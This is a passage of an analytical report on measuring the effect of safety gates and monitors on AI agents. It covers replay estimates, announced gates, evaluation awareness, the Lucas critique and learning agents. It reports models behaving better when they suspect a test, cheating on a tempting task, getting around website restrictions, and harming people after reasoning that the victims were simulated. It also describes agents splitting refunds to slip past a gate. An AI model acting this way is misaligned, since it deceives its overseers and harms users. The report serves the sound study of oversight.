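The evidence that the agent becomes easier to corrupt as its attempts run out is suggestive at best. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference between the fifth failure and the first is 6.1 points, with a rough 95% interval from −1 to 13. There is stronger evidence of a difference between nearly finished and mostly failing code, at 5.4 points with an interval from about 1 to 9.

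Even a precise difference between early and late feedback would be hard to interpret. A run ends when the agent succeeds, breaks the rules or reports that the tests are inconsistent, so the runs that reach a fifth failure are a selected group. The coin flip after the fifth failure gives a fair estimate for that group, but not for the runs that ended earlier. The comparison after the first failure also depends on the later coin flips. An agent that gets a neutral note at first may well receive hostile feedback later, which can make the first message's effect look smaller than it would be on its own.

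A security team may still want the average over the runs that reach a given point, because those are the runs an attacker would encounter there. To understand why the agent gives in, the team would need to restore the same runs and vary only the number of attempts left.

### Stronger agents and rare decisions

All three experiments used small models on benchmarks that the best models may already have mastered. In the retail and phone tasks, the agent was GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, and a much stronger reviewer, GPT-6 Luna with high reasoning effort, checked its calls. A company whose agent already uses the best available model has no stronger model to use as a reviewer, so it should expect a smaller benefit. Sawarni and colleagues leave open whether effects will shrink as agents improve or whether more capable agents will respond to interventions in new ways.

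With any agent, it is hard to estimate the effect of an intervention on a decision that rarely comes up. If the retail agent proposes a certain call in one run out of five, 2,280 runs contain 456 such calls, half of them reviewed. With success rates near 50%, a simple comparison of the two halves has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the agent proposes the call in one run out of 50, the margin is about 29 points. In ToolSandbox, the intervals for a tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes ranged from large losses to large gains with GPT-5 nano. Claude Haiku 5.5 never proposed that call, so no effect could be estimated. Klasnja and colleagues likewise consider the design unsuitable for very rare events, such as manic episodes.

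The design also requires software to identify the moments at which to randomise. It can do this for tool calls, but an operator might prefer to intervene when the agent sounds overconfident or contradicts something it said earlier. The operator would then need a reliable way to detect such moments, probably with another language model. The design also doesn't work for interventions that the agent requests for itself. If the agent can consult a reviewer at any time, the operator can randomise whether it is reminded to do so, but not whether it consults one.

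The most important decisions may be too risky to randomise. A fair coin would let half of all large refunds through unreviewed. The retailer could send every refund above $500 to a reviewer and randomise only the smaller ones, much as HeartSteps never sends suggestions to people who are driving, but the data on large refunds would lack overlap because none would go unreviewed. Randomly leaving only 5% of large refunds unreviewed would preserve some information at less risk, but each unreviewed case would carry a weight of 20 in the estimate, and the retailer would need many more runs for the same precision.

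## Agents that know about the intervention

The retailer could state its $50 refund limit in the agent's instructions as well as enforce it with a gate. The agent might then stop proposing large refunds, or start splitting them, before the gate has blocked anything. This is anticipation, a change in behaviour that happens before the intervention acts, because the agent knows or suspects it is there. An agent that hasn't been told about the gate may still infer it from an earlier refusal or from notes it kept from previous sessions. Anticipation can affect even runs in which the gate never fires, so an operator who looks only at blocked calls will miss it.

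### Which part of a replay estimate fails

Replay uses the logged harm for agreeing runs, where the old and new rules never differ. Zhao and colleagues justify this by proving that, if only the gate changes, every sequence of events up to the first deviation is equally likely under both rules. But a notice about the gate also changes the agent's instructions, which can change its messages from the first one onwards.

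Suppose the retailer has 1,000 logged runs. In 200 of them the agent proposes a refund above $50, which a stopping gate would block. Of the other 800, 30 end in a payment the customer wasn't entitled to. If stopped runs cause no harm, replay predicts a harm rate of 3%. Now suppose the agent's instructions mention the limit, and in 80 of the 200 runs it splits the refund into smaller ones that the gate allows. In 20 of those 80 runs, the customer wasn't entitled to the money. The gate now stops only 120 runs, and 50 of the remaining 880 are harmful, so the harm rate across all 1,000 runs is 5%.

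The first term of the replay formula, the harm in agreeing runs, has risen from 3% to 5%. The second term is wrong too, because the gate stops 12% of runs instead of 20%. The second error doesn't affect harm here, but it would affect task success if the retailer counts every stop as a failure.

Re-runs from saved points don't fix this, because they leave out the agreeing runs and continue the others from steps that an uninformed agent took. Showing the agent the notice at the restored step would test how it reacts to learning about the gate halfway through, which is a different intervention. To measure anticipation, the retailer has to start new runs with the notice in place.

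### A test with an announced gate

Zhao and colleagues tested anticipation with their smaller bash agent. They ran each of 400 combinations of task and random seed three times: once without a gate, once with a stopping gate that the prompt didn't mention, and once with the same gate announced in the prompt.

| | Runs the gate ended | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 152 of 400 (replay) | 10 of 400 |
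| Unannounced gate | 153 of 400 | 10 of 400 |
| Announced gate | 181 of 400 | 10 of 400 |

Replay predicted almost exactly how often the unannounced gate would end a run. For the announced gate, its estimate was 7.25 percentage points too low (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.2). Warned agents triggered the gate more often, though one might expect a warning to have the opposite effect.

The test doesn't show whether the agent reacted to the meaning of the notice or whether any extra text in the prompt would have changed its behaviour. The test is also weak evidence about harm, because with 10 harmful runs in each group it could easily have missed a difference of about 2 points. An earlier test with 300 announced runs found no effect, but a comparison of that size has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it doesn't contradict the later result. Together, the two tests are only moderate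 evidence that this notice mattered.

### Separating the notice from the block

The experiment lacked a fourth group, in which the prompt announces a gate that doesn't block anything. With all four groups, a company can measure the effects of the notice and the block separately. These are invented harm rates for such a trial:

| | Gate inactive | Gate active |
|---|---|---|
| Not announced | 10% | 6% |
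| Announced | 7% | 5% |

Blocking lowers harm by 4 points if the agent doesn't know about the gate, but by only 2 points if it does. Telling the agent about the gate lowers harm by 3 points if the gate is inactive and by 1 point if it is active. Doing both lowers harm by 5 points, less than the 7 points their separate effects add up to, because a warned agent no longer attempts some of the actions the gate would have blocked.

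A company that compared only its current system (10%) with an announced, active gate (5%) would correctly estimate the combined effect of the announcement and the gate at 5 points. But it might credit the gate with all 5 points and keep paying for a monitoring model that reduces harm by only 2 points more than the announcement in the prompt does alone.

The usual formula for an 80% chance of detection gives about 720 runs per group for the 4-point effect of the hidden gate and about 1,350 for the 3-point effect of the notice. Detecting the 2-point overlap between them requires about 5,080 runs per group, or about 20,000 across the four groups, because the overlap is a difference between two differences and its estimate includes the noise from all four.

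With a stopping gate, the company can skip the group in which the gate is both announced and active. An agent that has read the notice should behave the same way up to the first block whether or not the gate is active, so replaying the gate on the announced but inactive runs should predict what happens when it is active. The company could also use those runs to compare several thresholds, provided the notice doesn't name one. This method fails if the agent remembers earlier runs and has learned that the gate is inactive.

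The company could test whether the meaning of the notice matters by adding a group whose prompt contains unrelated text of the same length. Xiao and colleagues' placebo refresh, which ran the query but hid the result, served the same purpose.

### Blinding in human trials

In a blinded drug trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, so both groups have the same expectations. Some studies of alcohol and caffeine vary the expectation as well, using the balanced placebo design, which has the same four groups as above. Researchers give participants either the real drink or an imitation, then tell half of each group that it is real and the other half that it isn't.

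People may also act differently because someone is watching. For example, hospital staff clean their hands more often when they can see an auditor. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after factory studies in the 1920s and 1930s, although later analyses found only weak signs of it in the original data.

An operator can easily blind an agent at first by leaving the gate out of its instructions. With a retry gate, however, the agent learns that the gate exists at the first refusal, much as patients can infer from side effects that they are taking the real drug. Drug trials use blinding to exclude the effect of expectation, but a retailer may be happy for the agent to behave well because it expects a gate.

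### Agents that recognise a test

Estimates from sandboxes, re-runs and simulated users have a broader version of the same problem, because an agent may realise that it isn't in real use. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

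A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic's audit looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

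*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether telling a model that its behaviour is being measured changes how often it cheats. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The runs with and without the line correspond to the two groups without an active gate in the four-group design. A gate tested with the line in place could prevent cheating in at most 7% of Fable 5.2's runs. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task.

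Recognising a test can also make behaviour look worse than it is. OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real cases from its coding tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

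A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. The success rate was 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. These guesses were not assigned at random, so a confusing case might have caused both the wrong guess and the failure. The test cases also matched real ones only approximately. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its absolute numbers were inaccurate.

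If an agent recognises a test and behaves differently, the bias cancels out of the intervention's estimated effect only if recognition shifts the results by the same amount with and without the intervention. Suppose a gate halves the share of runs in which an agent ignores a warning, both in the test and in real use. If the share without the gate is 50% in the test and 25% in real use, the test shows a reduction of 25 percentage points, while the real reduction is 12.5.

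When an agent can tell it is being tested, it can also be unclear whether an intervention worked. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a UK AISI evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but bad behaviour should not be discounted in the same way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people its actions affected were simulated. It also often acted harmfully in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be hurt. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such harmful behaviour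 as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

More realistic tests should help. Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, but the company admits that its measures of test awareness are imperfect. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. Agents can recognise even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent.

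The agent noticing the simulation is a particular risk in re-runs with simulated customers, because the re-run switches from recording to simulation at the step where the intervention acts. A placebo re-run helps because it makes the same switch at the same step. It doesn't help if the intervention makes the agent ask the simulated customer more questions, which gives the agent more chances to notice.

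Operators can search an agent's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but they will miss any suspicion the agent doesn't write down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Test recognition is least of a problem in a live trial because the work is real. Models sometimes suspect a test even then, but random assignment spreads those suspicions evenly between the groups unless the intervention itself arouses them.

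### Whether to announce the gate

One view is that a company should test the system exactly as it will be used. If the agent's instructions will mention the refund limit, the trial should mention it too, because the company needs to know the harm rate it will get in use. A trial that hides the limit would also miss some benefits of the notice. For example, an agent that knows about the limit can explain it to the customer from the start, instead of promising $80 and then having to take it back.

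If the agent isn't told about the gate, the result doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the sentence describing it. Researchers can measure what the agent attempts without a warning, and how much of that the gate catches. They can also still use existing logs for replay.

Knowing about a restriction doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of this behaviour was working around a restriction instead of stopping when the task couldn't be finished as given. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended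 actions on US govt websites*.

These incidents are a good reason not to assume that a notice can only reduce harm, but they can't show how often Claude stopped as it should have, or whether announcing a restriction makes workarounds more likely. If an announced limit makes a task impossible, the company should also tell the agent what to do instead, such as handing the case to a person, and test that instruction as part of the intervention.

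The company should base its main estimate on the version it plans to use, since that is the one its customers will encounter. If it plans to announce the gate, a hidden-gate group is still worth the extra runs when the potential harm is serious. In the invented example, if the agent started to ignore the notice, the harm rate would rise from 5% to 6% with the gate active, but from 7% to 10% with the notice alone.

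## Why an estimate may stop holding when the system adapts

Suppose the retailer runs a flawless trial of its $50 refund limit. It randomises 13,480 sessions, gives the agent the instructions it will have in normal use, loses no data, and finds that the limit lowers the harm rate from 5% to 4%. The limit may still not achieve the same reduction next year. By then, customers may have learned to split their claims, the provider may have replaced the model, and staff may check refunds less carefully because they trust the limit. The retailer tested one system under one set of rules, and random assignment doesn't show how a different system would behave.

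### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a new economic policy changes how firms and consumers respond to prices, incomes and taxes. People decide what to do partly by forecasting, and their forecasts depend on the policy in force. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, applied to the statistical models that governments were using to evaluate policies. Researchers estimated these responses from past data, then simulated a new policy on the assumption that the responses would stay the same.

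Lucas's argument holds even if the model describes behaviour under the old policy perfectly, so it also applies to a perfect randomised trial.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier researchers had estimated its effect as if firms expected the credit to last for ever. But governments use such credits to stimulate investment in bad years, so firms may expect a credit to disappear soon and hurry to buy while it lasts. Take a machine that costs $100, a credit of 10%, and Lucas's figures of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for wear. The cost of owning the machine for a year is the price plus the cost of capital, minus what the machine is worth at the end:

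| What firms expect | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credit never changes | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| The credit lasts one year and returns after five years on average | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |

In the second row, a firm that buys with the credit pays $90 for a machine that will be worth $85 a year later, because new machines will cost $100 again. In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to the saving, so the temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method predicts. For a credit that comes and goes every year, the effect is about 7 times the prediction. Lucas expected the true ratios to be somewhat smaller, since firms can't adjust their equipment within a year.

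People may also respond differently to a trial because it is temporary. If customers know that the refund limit will end in four weeks, some will put off larger claims until then, and the trial will overstate how much a permanent limit reduces refunds. Randomisation doesn't remove this error, because the customers under the limit do claim less that month.

Lucas also warned that a good forecasting record says little about whether a model can evaluate policies. In a simplified version of another of the paper's examples, output rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than people expected:

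output − trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

With k = 0.5 and expected inflation of 2%, a year of 4% inflation goes with output 1% above trend. If a government keeps inflation at 4% to sustain the extra output, people come to expect 4%, and output returns to its trend. The old relationship forecast well until the government based its policy on it. Forecasters of the time kept their models accurate by refitting them often and giving recent data extra weight, much as Arena does with recent sessions. This helps a model track changes that have already happened, but not predict the response to a rule nobody has tried.

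The critique shows that responses can shift, but not by how much. Keynesian economists tested for such shifts and questioned whether they explained why unemployment and inflation both rose in the 1970s. The size of any shift in agents' responses also needs to be measured. Lucas argued that policies can still be evaluated when they follow a fixed rule that people understand, because people's responses then become predictable.

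### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the same feedback in machine learning. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest for that reason, and thereby makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that result when a model with parameters θ is in use. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

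θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a data point Z. Retraining a stable model on new data returns the same model.

Suppose the retailer uses a model to predict the harm rate of large refunds. Staff check more refunds when the predicted rate, s, is higher, so the actual harm rate is 12% − 0.5s. The prediction is stable when it equals the actual rate, which happens at s = 8%. A model trained before anyone used its predictions would predict 12%. Staff would then check more refunds, harm would fall to 6%, and a retrained model would predict 6%. The next rounds of retraining would give 9%, 7.5% and so on towards 8%.

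Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the refund example, a change in the prediction must cause a smaller change in the harm rate. If the harm rate were 12% − s, the forecasts would alternate between 12% and 0% for ever. A stable point may not even exist. If staff checked every refund when the prediction was 50% or more and none otherwise, and unchecked refunds always caused harm while checked ones never did, every prediction would be wrong. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to neural networks by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

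A stable model need not be the most accurate one. In the refund example, a forecast of 18.5% has the smallest expected squared error, even though it is too high. Because of this forecast, staff check so many refunds that the harm rate falls to 2.75%, and rarer events are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the best model are close if the response to the model is weak and the loss is strongly curved.

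Accuracy is also poor evidence that a model is useful. At the stable point, the model forecasts 8% harm and 8% occurs, but the forecast would be just as accurate if the model had raised harm from 4% instead of lowering it from 12%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes models that shape the data and whose predictions no practical test can tell from the true outcomes, and discusses whether such models are valuable. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a model, compared with having none, from the effect of retraining it. For the retailer, retraining at the stable point changes nothing. Deployment has lowered harm by 4 percentage points, but data collected entirely under the model can't show that reduction.

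This theory partly addresses the sceptic's objection, because a system that adapts may reach a stable point. But Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model would produce the same data whenever it was in use. Customers who keep discovering new ways to split a claim violate that assumption, and the stable point then moves.

### Agents that learn from their own runs

The agent may also be learning. Suppose the retailer retrains its agent every night on the day's runs and wants to know the effect of leaving out one bad run. Replay would retrain the agent without that run and keep the later runs as recorded. But an agent with different training would have behaved differently the next day and produced different runs to learn from. Gill and colleagues' replay left out the same effect when they planned their rule for stopping training attempts early.

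Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, splits the true effect into two parts. Let c be a possible sequence of later data, Q(c) its probability, and F(c) the performance of the final agent after learning from it. Expected performance is the sum of Q(c) × F(c) over all possible sequences. If the agent gives one observation slightly more weight w in its learning, both Q and F can change, and the product rule from calculus gives

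true effect = Σ_c Q(c) × dF(c)/dw + Σ_c dQ(c)/dw × F(c)

The first sum is the average replay effect, which holds the later data fixed. The second sum is the effect of a shift in the later data. The second sum is zero if the later data don't depend on what the agent has learned, or if all possible sequences of later data lead to the same performance.

One might hope that enough replays would reveal the second sum. Rege proves that they can't, using environments that look identical in every replay but respond differently when the agent changes. Each has two rounds. The first observation leaves the agent in state 0 if the agent learns from it normally, and in state −1 if the agent ignores it. In the second round, the agent succeeds with probability

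1 / (1 + e^(−γ × state))

where γ is a property of the environment. The final score is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure.

In state 0, the probability of success is 50% whatever γ is, so the logs look the same in every environment. The replays also look the same, because each recorded continuation is scored by its recorded outcome, which ignoring the first observation never changes. But if the agent had ignored that observation during the run, its chance of success would have fallen to 1.8% if γ = 4 and risen to 98.2% if γ = −4. Even an analyst who knew the probability of every possible log and the result of every possible replay couldn't tell which environment the agent was in.

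### Replay with the wrong sign

Rege also uses a two-armed bandit to show that replay can get the direction of an effect wrong. A two-armed bandit is a simple learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options and sees the reward only for the one it chose. For the retailer, option A could be a voucher and option B a replacement item.

The agent initially chooses A 25% of the time. In the first round it chooses A, the customer is satisfied, and the update raises the probability of A to p = 50%. In the second round, a success with A adds 2/p to the log-odds of A, ln(p / (1 − p)), a success with B subtracts 2/(1 − p), and a failure changes nothing. A always succeeds and B succeeds 95% of the time. Rege's proof sets only limits on B's success rate and the size of the second step, and the values used here produce the reversal.

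What happens to the final probability of A if the agent gives the first success 3.6% more weight? The extra weight raises p after the first round from 50% to 51%:

| Second round | Chance if p = 50% | Chance if p = 51% | Final probability of A if p = 50% | Final probability of A if p = 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 50% | 51% | 98.20% | 98.13% |
| B succeeds | 47.5% | 46.55% | 1.80% | 1.73% |
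| B fails | 2.5% | 2.45% | 50% | 51% |

Without the extra weight, the final probability of A averages 51.21%. Replay combines the old chances in the first column with the new results in the last column, which gives 51.16%, so it estimates that the extra weight makes the agent slightly less likely to choose A. Using the new chances as well gives 52.10%, an increase of 0.9 points. Per unit of weight, the replay estimate is about −0.012 and the true effect is about +0.246.

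Replay gets the direction of the effect wrong because each update divides by the probability of the option chosen. When A was already more likely, a success with A raises its log-odds by less, and a success with B lowers them by more. Replay captures this small loss for A but misses that the agent now tries A more often, and that a single success with A almost settles the choice in A's favour. However, the steps in this example are very large, and a well-designed agent would not go from 50% to 98% certainty after one satisfied customer.

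### When logs are enough for a learning agent

Logs do determine the true effect if the agent influences later data only through its own choices, the probabilities of those choices are known, and there is overlap. The analyst can then replay the altered agent and apply importance weights to its later choices, provided they know exactly how the agent learns and can score the final agent. In the bandit, the weights are 0.51 / 0.50 = 1.02 for A and 0.49 / 0.50 = 0.98 for B, and applying them to the replayed results gives the correct 52.10%. Over many rounds, the weights become as unstable as they are for long runs.

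Yahoo!'s front page met the main condition, since showing a visitor one article hardly affected who visited next. The retailer may not meet it, because more customers will complain if they hear that the agent has become generous with vouchers. Rege proves that when the agent's learning affects its customers or rewards in an unknown way, the log no longer determines the effect.

Logs are also nearly enough if the agent learns in small steps. For a bandit in which both options keep a reasonable chance of being chosen, Rege shows that the gap between the replay effect and the true effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the replay effect shrinks only in proportion to the rate. But this guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer. If each option always has at least a 20% chance and ten rounds remain, Rege's formulas imply that a learning rate of 0.0001 keeps the gap below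 about 6% of the largest possible replay effect. With 100 rounds remaining, the rate must be 100 times smaller for the same guarantee. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

One compromise is to let the altered agent collect new data for a few rounds and use replay only after that. Rege proves that the remaining error comes entirely from the later rounds. *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) simulates the agent's whole learning process from past data. In preliminary experiments, the method did better when it first inferred the environment's hidden state, but a simulation built from logs still relies on assumptions about how the environment would respond.

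### A new model and an inherited workspace

Even an agent that never learns from its runs can change when the provider releases a new model. Zhao and colleagues gave a newer model the recorded inputs and random seeds from 99 logged runs. The newer model reproduced none of the runs, while the original model reproduced all 99.

This result shows that replay can't use old logs to evaluate the new model, but not that a gate would affect the new model differently. A model reproduces a run only if it makes every decision exactly as recorded, and two models can word their commands differently while doing equal harm. Even the original model reproduced only two of the 99 runs when the server used different numerical routines, and one when it used a different numerical precision. Zhao and colleagues did not estimate the new model's harm rate.

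The small cheating experiment with two versions of Claude Fable is more direct evidence that an intervention's effect can change between models. The line about measuring behaviour had a much larger effect on version 5.2 than on version 5.1, so an estimate from 5.1 would have been far too low for 5.2. Other interventions may depend much less on the model.

An estimate can also fail because an agent's surroundings change. Zhao and colleagues ran 1,600 relays in which one agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, then a second agent with no memory of that work continued in the same workspace for up to eight. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of relays. When the researchers tested it alone on the same tasks from a clean workspace, it broke them in 17.8% of runs, a difference of 6.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.8). A company that relied on the test of the second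 agent alone would have overestimated how often it broke the rules in relays by more than half.

The separate tests were also misleading about how the two agents behave together. The first agent broke the rules in 16.9% of relays. Both agents did in 8.5%, and at least one did in about 20%. If their violations were independent, those last two figures would be about 2% and 26%. The difference is probably partly because some tasks make any agent more likely to break the rules.

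The clean-start estimate for the relay was wrong because it omitted the files in the first agent's workspace. When the researchers started the second agent from a saved copy of that workspace, its harm rate was 11.8%, close to the 11.5% in the real relay. This kind of correction is much harder when the change is in customers' expectations or in the model itself.

### Assigning groups or blocks of time

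When runs interfere with one another, some estimates fail as soon as a company extends an intervention to everyone, even if nobody has learned anything new. Suppose 100 customers want a kettle and the retailer has 70. It tests a faster ordering agent on half of them, and 40 of those 50 get a kettle, compared with 30 of the 50 in the control group, an improvement of 20 percentage points. If the retailer gives everyone the faster agent, 70 customers will still get a kettle, so the effect on sales is zero.

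One remedy is to randomise whole groups that share the scarce resource. The retailer could randomly assign each warehouse, with all its customers, to the old or the new agent. The comparison would include competition for stock within a warehouse but miss effects that spread between warehouses, such as advice on social media about splitting refunds. Larger groups capture more of these effects but leave fewer groups to compare.

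If all sessions share the same stock or reviewers, the retailer can randomise blocks of time instead, a design called a switchback. It might flip a coin each morning to decide whether all sessions that day use the refund limit. The precision of the estimate then depends more on the number of days than on the number of sessions. If the retailer runs each rule for 14 days and the daily harm rate has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 points, however many customers it serves each day.

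Effects that outlast a block are a problem for this design. For example, kettles that sell out on Monday are still out of stock on Tuesday. The retailer can use longer blocks or leave out the first hours after each switch, but both reduce the amount of data. Frequent switching also gives nobody time to get used to either rule, so the trial measures the response to an unpredictable limit. As with Lucas's tax credit, people may respond quite differently to a permanent limit.

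The retailer can also test whether the limit's effect depends on how widely it is applied. It could impose the limit on 10% of customers in some regions and 90% in others, choosing the regions at random. If the harm rate among customers without the limit differs between the two groups of regions, the limit affects people it doesn't apply to. These designs deal well with interference during the trial, but they don't show what customers will learn after it ends.

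### Repeating the trial after each release

Because a new model may respond differently, the retailer would need to run the trial again after each model change. At 2,000 sessions a day, the trial of 13,480 sessions takes about a week. That is feasible if the model changes twice a year, but if it changes every month, the retailer would be testing about a quarter of the time. The retailer also has to detect each change. Checking whether the model still reproduces old runs would give too many false alarms, since a harmless change in the server's numerical routines can alter nearly every run.

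A repeat trial of the same size is large enough to check whether an effect of about one point still exists, but not whether it has changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the reduction in harm has halved from 1 point to 0.5, the retailer would need roughly 55,000 sessions per group in each of the two trials, about eight times the original number. With smaller trials, the estimates will vary between releases even if the true effect stays the same.

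Repeated trials are more useful when analysed together. If the effects of ten consecutive releases differ by no more than chance would explain, the retailer has some reason to expect a similar effect from the eleventh. If they vary widely, it should treat any single estimate as provisional. Pooling the trials is the most practical answer to the sceptic because it measures how quickly estimates go out of date. This approach can still fail when a release is unlike the earlier ones, for example because the new model is the first to recognise the gate.

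### Keeping a small control group

The retailer could also permanently exempt 5% of its customers from the refund limit. The comparison then continues as models and customers' habits change, and the data reflect those changes even if nobody notices them. It also measures the effect of having a limit at all, which comparisons between successive versions of the limit would miss.

With 2,000 sessions a day, the control group would have about 3,000 sessions a month. If the harm rates are still 5% without the limit and 4% with it, the margin of error for the effect would be about 0.8 points after one month and 0.5 points after three. A sudden large change would be detected quickly, but a slow decline might take most of a year. Over a year, the control group would have about 365 harmful runs that the limit would have prevented. A company might accept that if the harms are small overpayments, but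 probably shouldn't if they involve deleted customer data.

Over time, the control group also becomes less like a company that never introduced the limit. Its customers read the same advice on splitting claims as everyone else. If the retailer retrains its agent on all its runs, the agent that serves the control group will have learned mostly from runs under the limit. The comparison then shows what would happen if the retailer lifted the limit for a few customers, which may differ from the effect of abolishing it for everyone. Training a separate agent only on the control group's runs would solve part of this problem, but that agent would have a twentieth of the data and might perform worse for that reason alone.

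### Modelling what stays fixed

Lucas's own remedy was to estimate how people's responses change as the policy changes, then use that relationship to predict the response to a new policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applied this idea to existing models of the US economy by letting people's expectations respond to each simulated rule for money growth. The retailer could randomise limits of $30, $50 and $100 and estimate how claims depend on the limit. It could then make a reasonably safe prediction for a limit of $70, but could only guess at the effect of a $500 limit.

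This approach solves the problem only if something in the model stays fixed. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that other economists applied the Lucas critique to this strategy too. People who have seen a rule change may expect it to change again, so their response depends on how they think the government chooses its rules. If a retailer adjusted its refund limit every quarter, its customers would learn to wait for the next adjustment.

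The method works best where the fixed part is physical or written in code. In their video simulator, Alomar and colleagues could assume that a player's choice of picture quality doesn't alter the network's capacity. Nobody has a comparable law for how a language model reacts to a refusal. But a gate that checks every proposed payment and refuses any above $50 will block a single $80 refund whichever model proposes it, as long as the agent has no other way to pay and nobody changes the gate. Zhang and colleagues' strict airline gate had this property.

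The retailer therefore needs no trial to know that its limit will still prevent single payments above $50 next year. But it has to keep measuring how much money customers obtain through smaller payments, vouchers and appeals to staff, because that depends on behaviour that can change with every release and every new trick.
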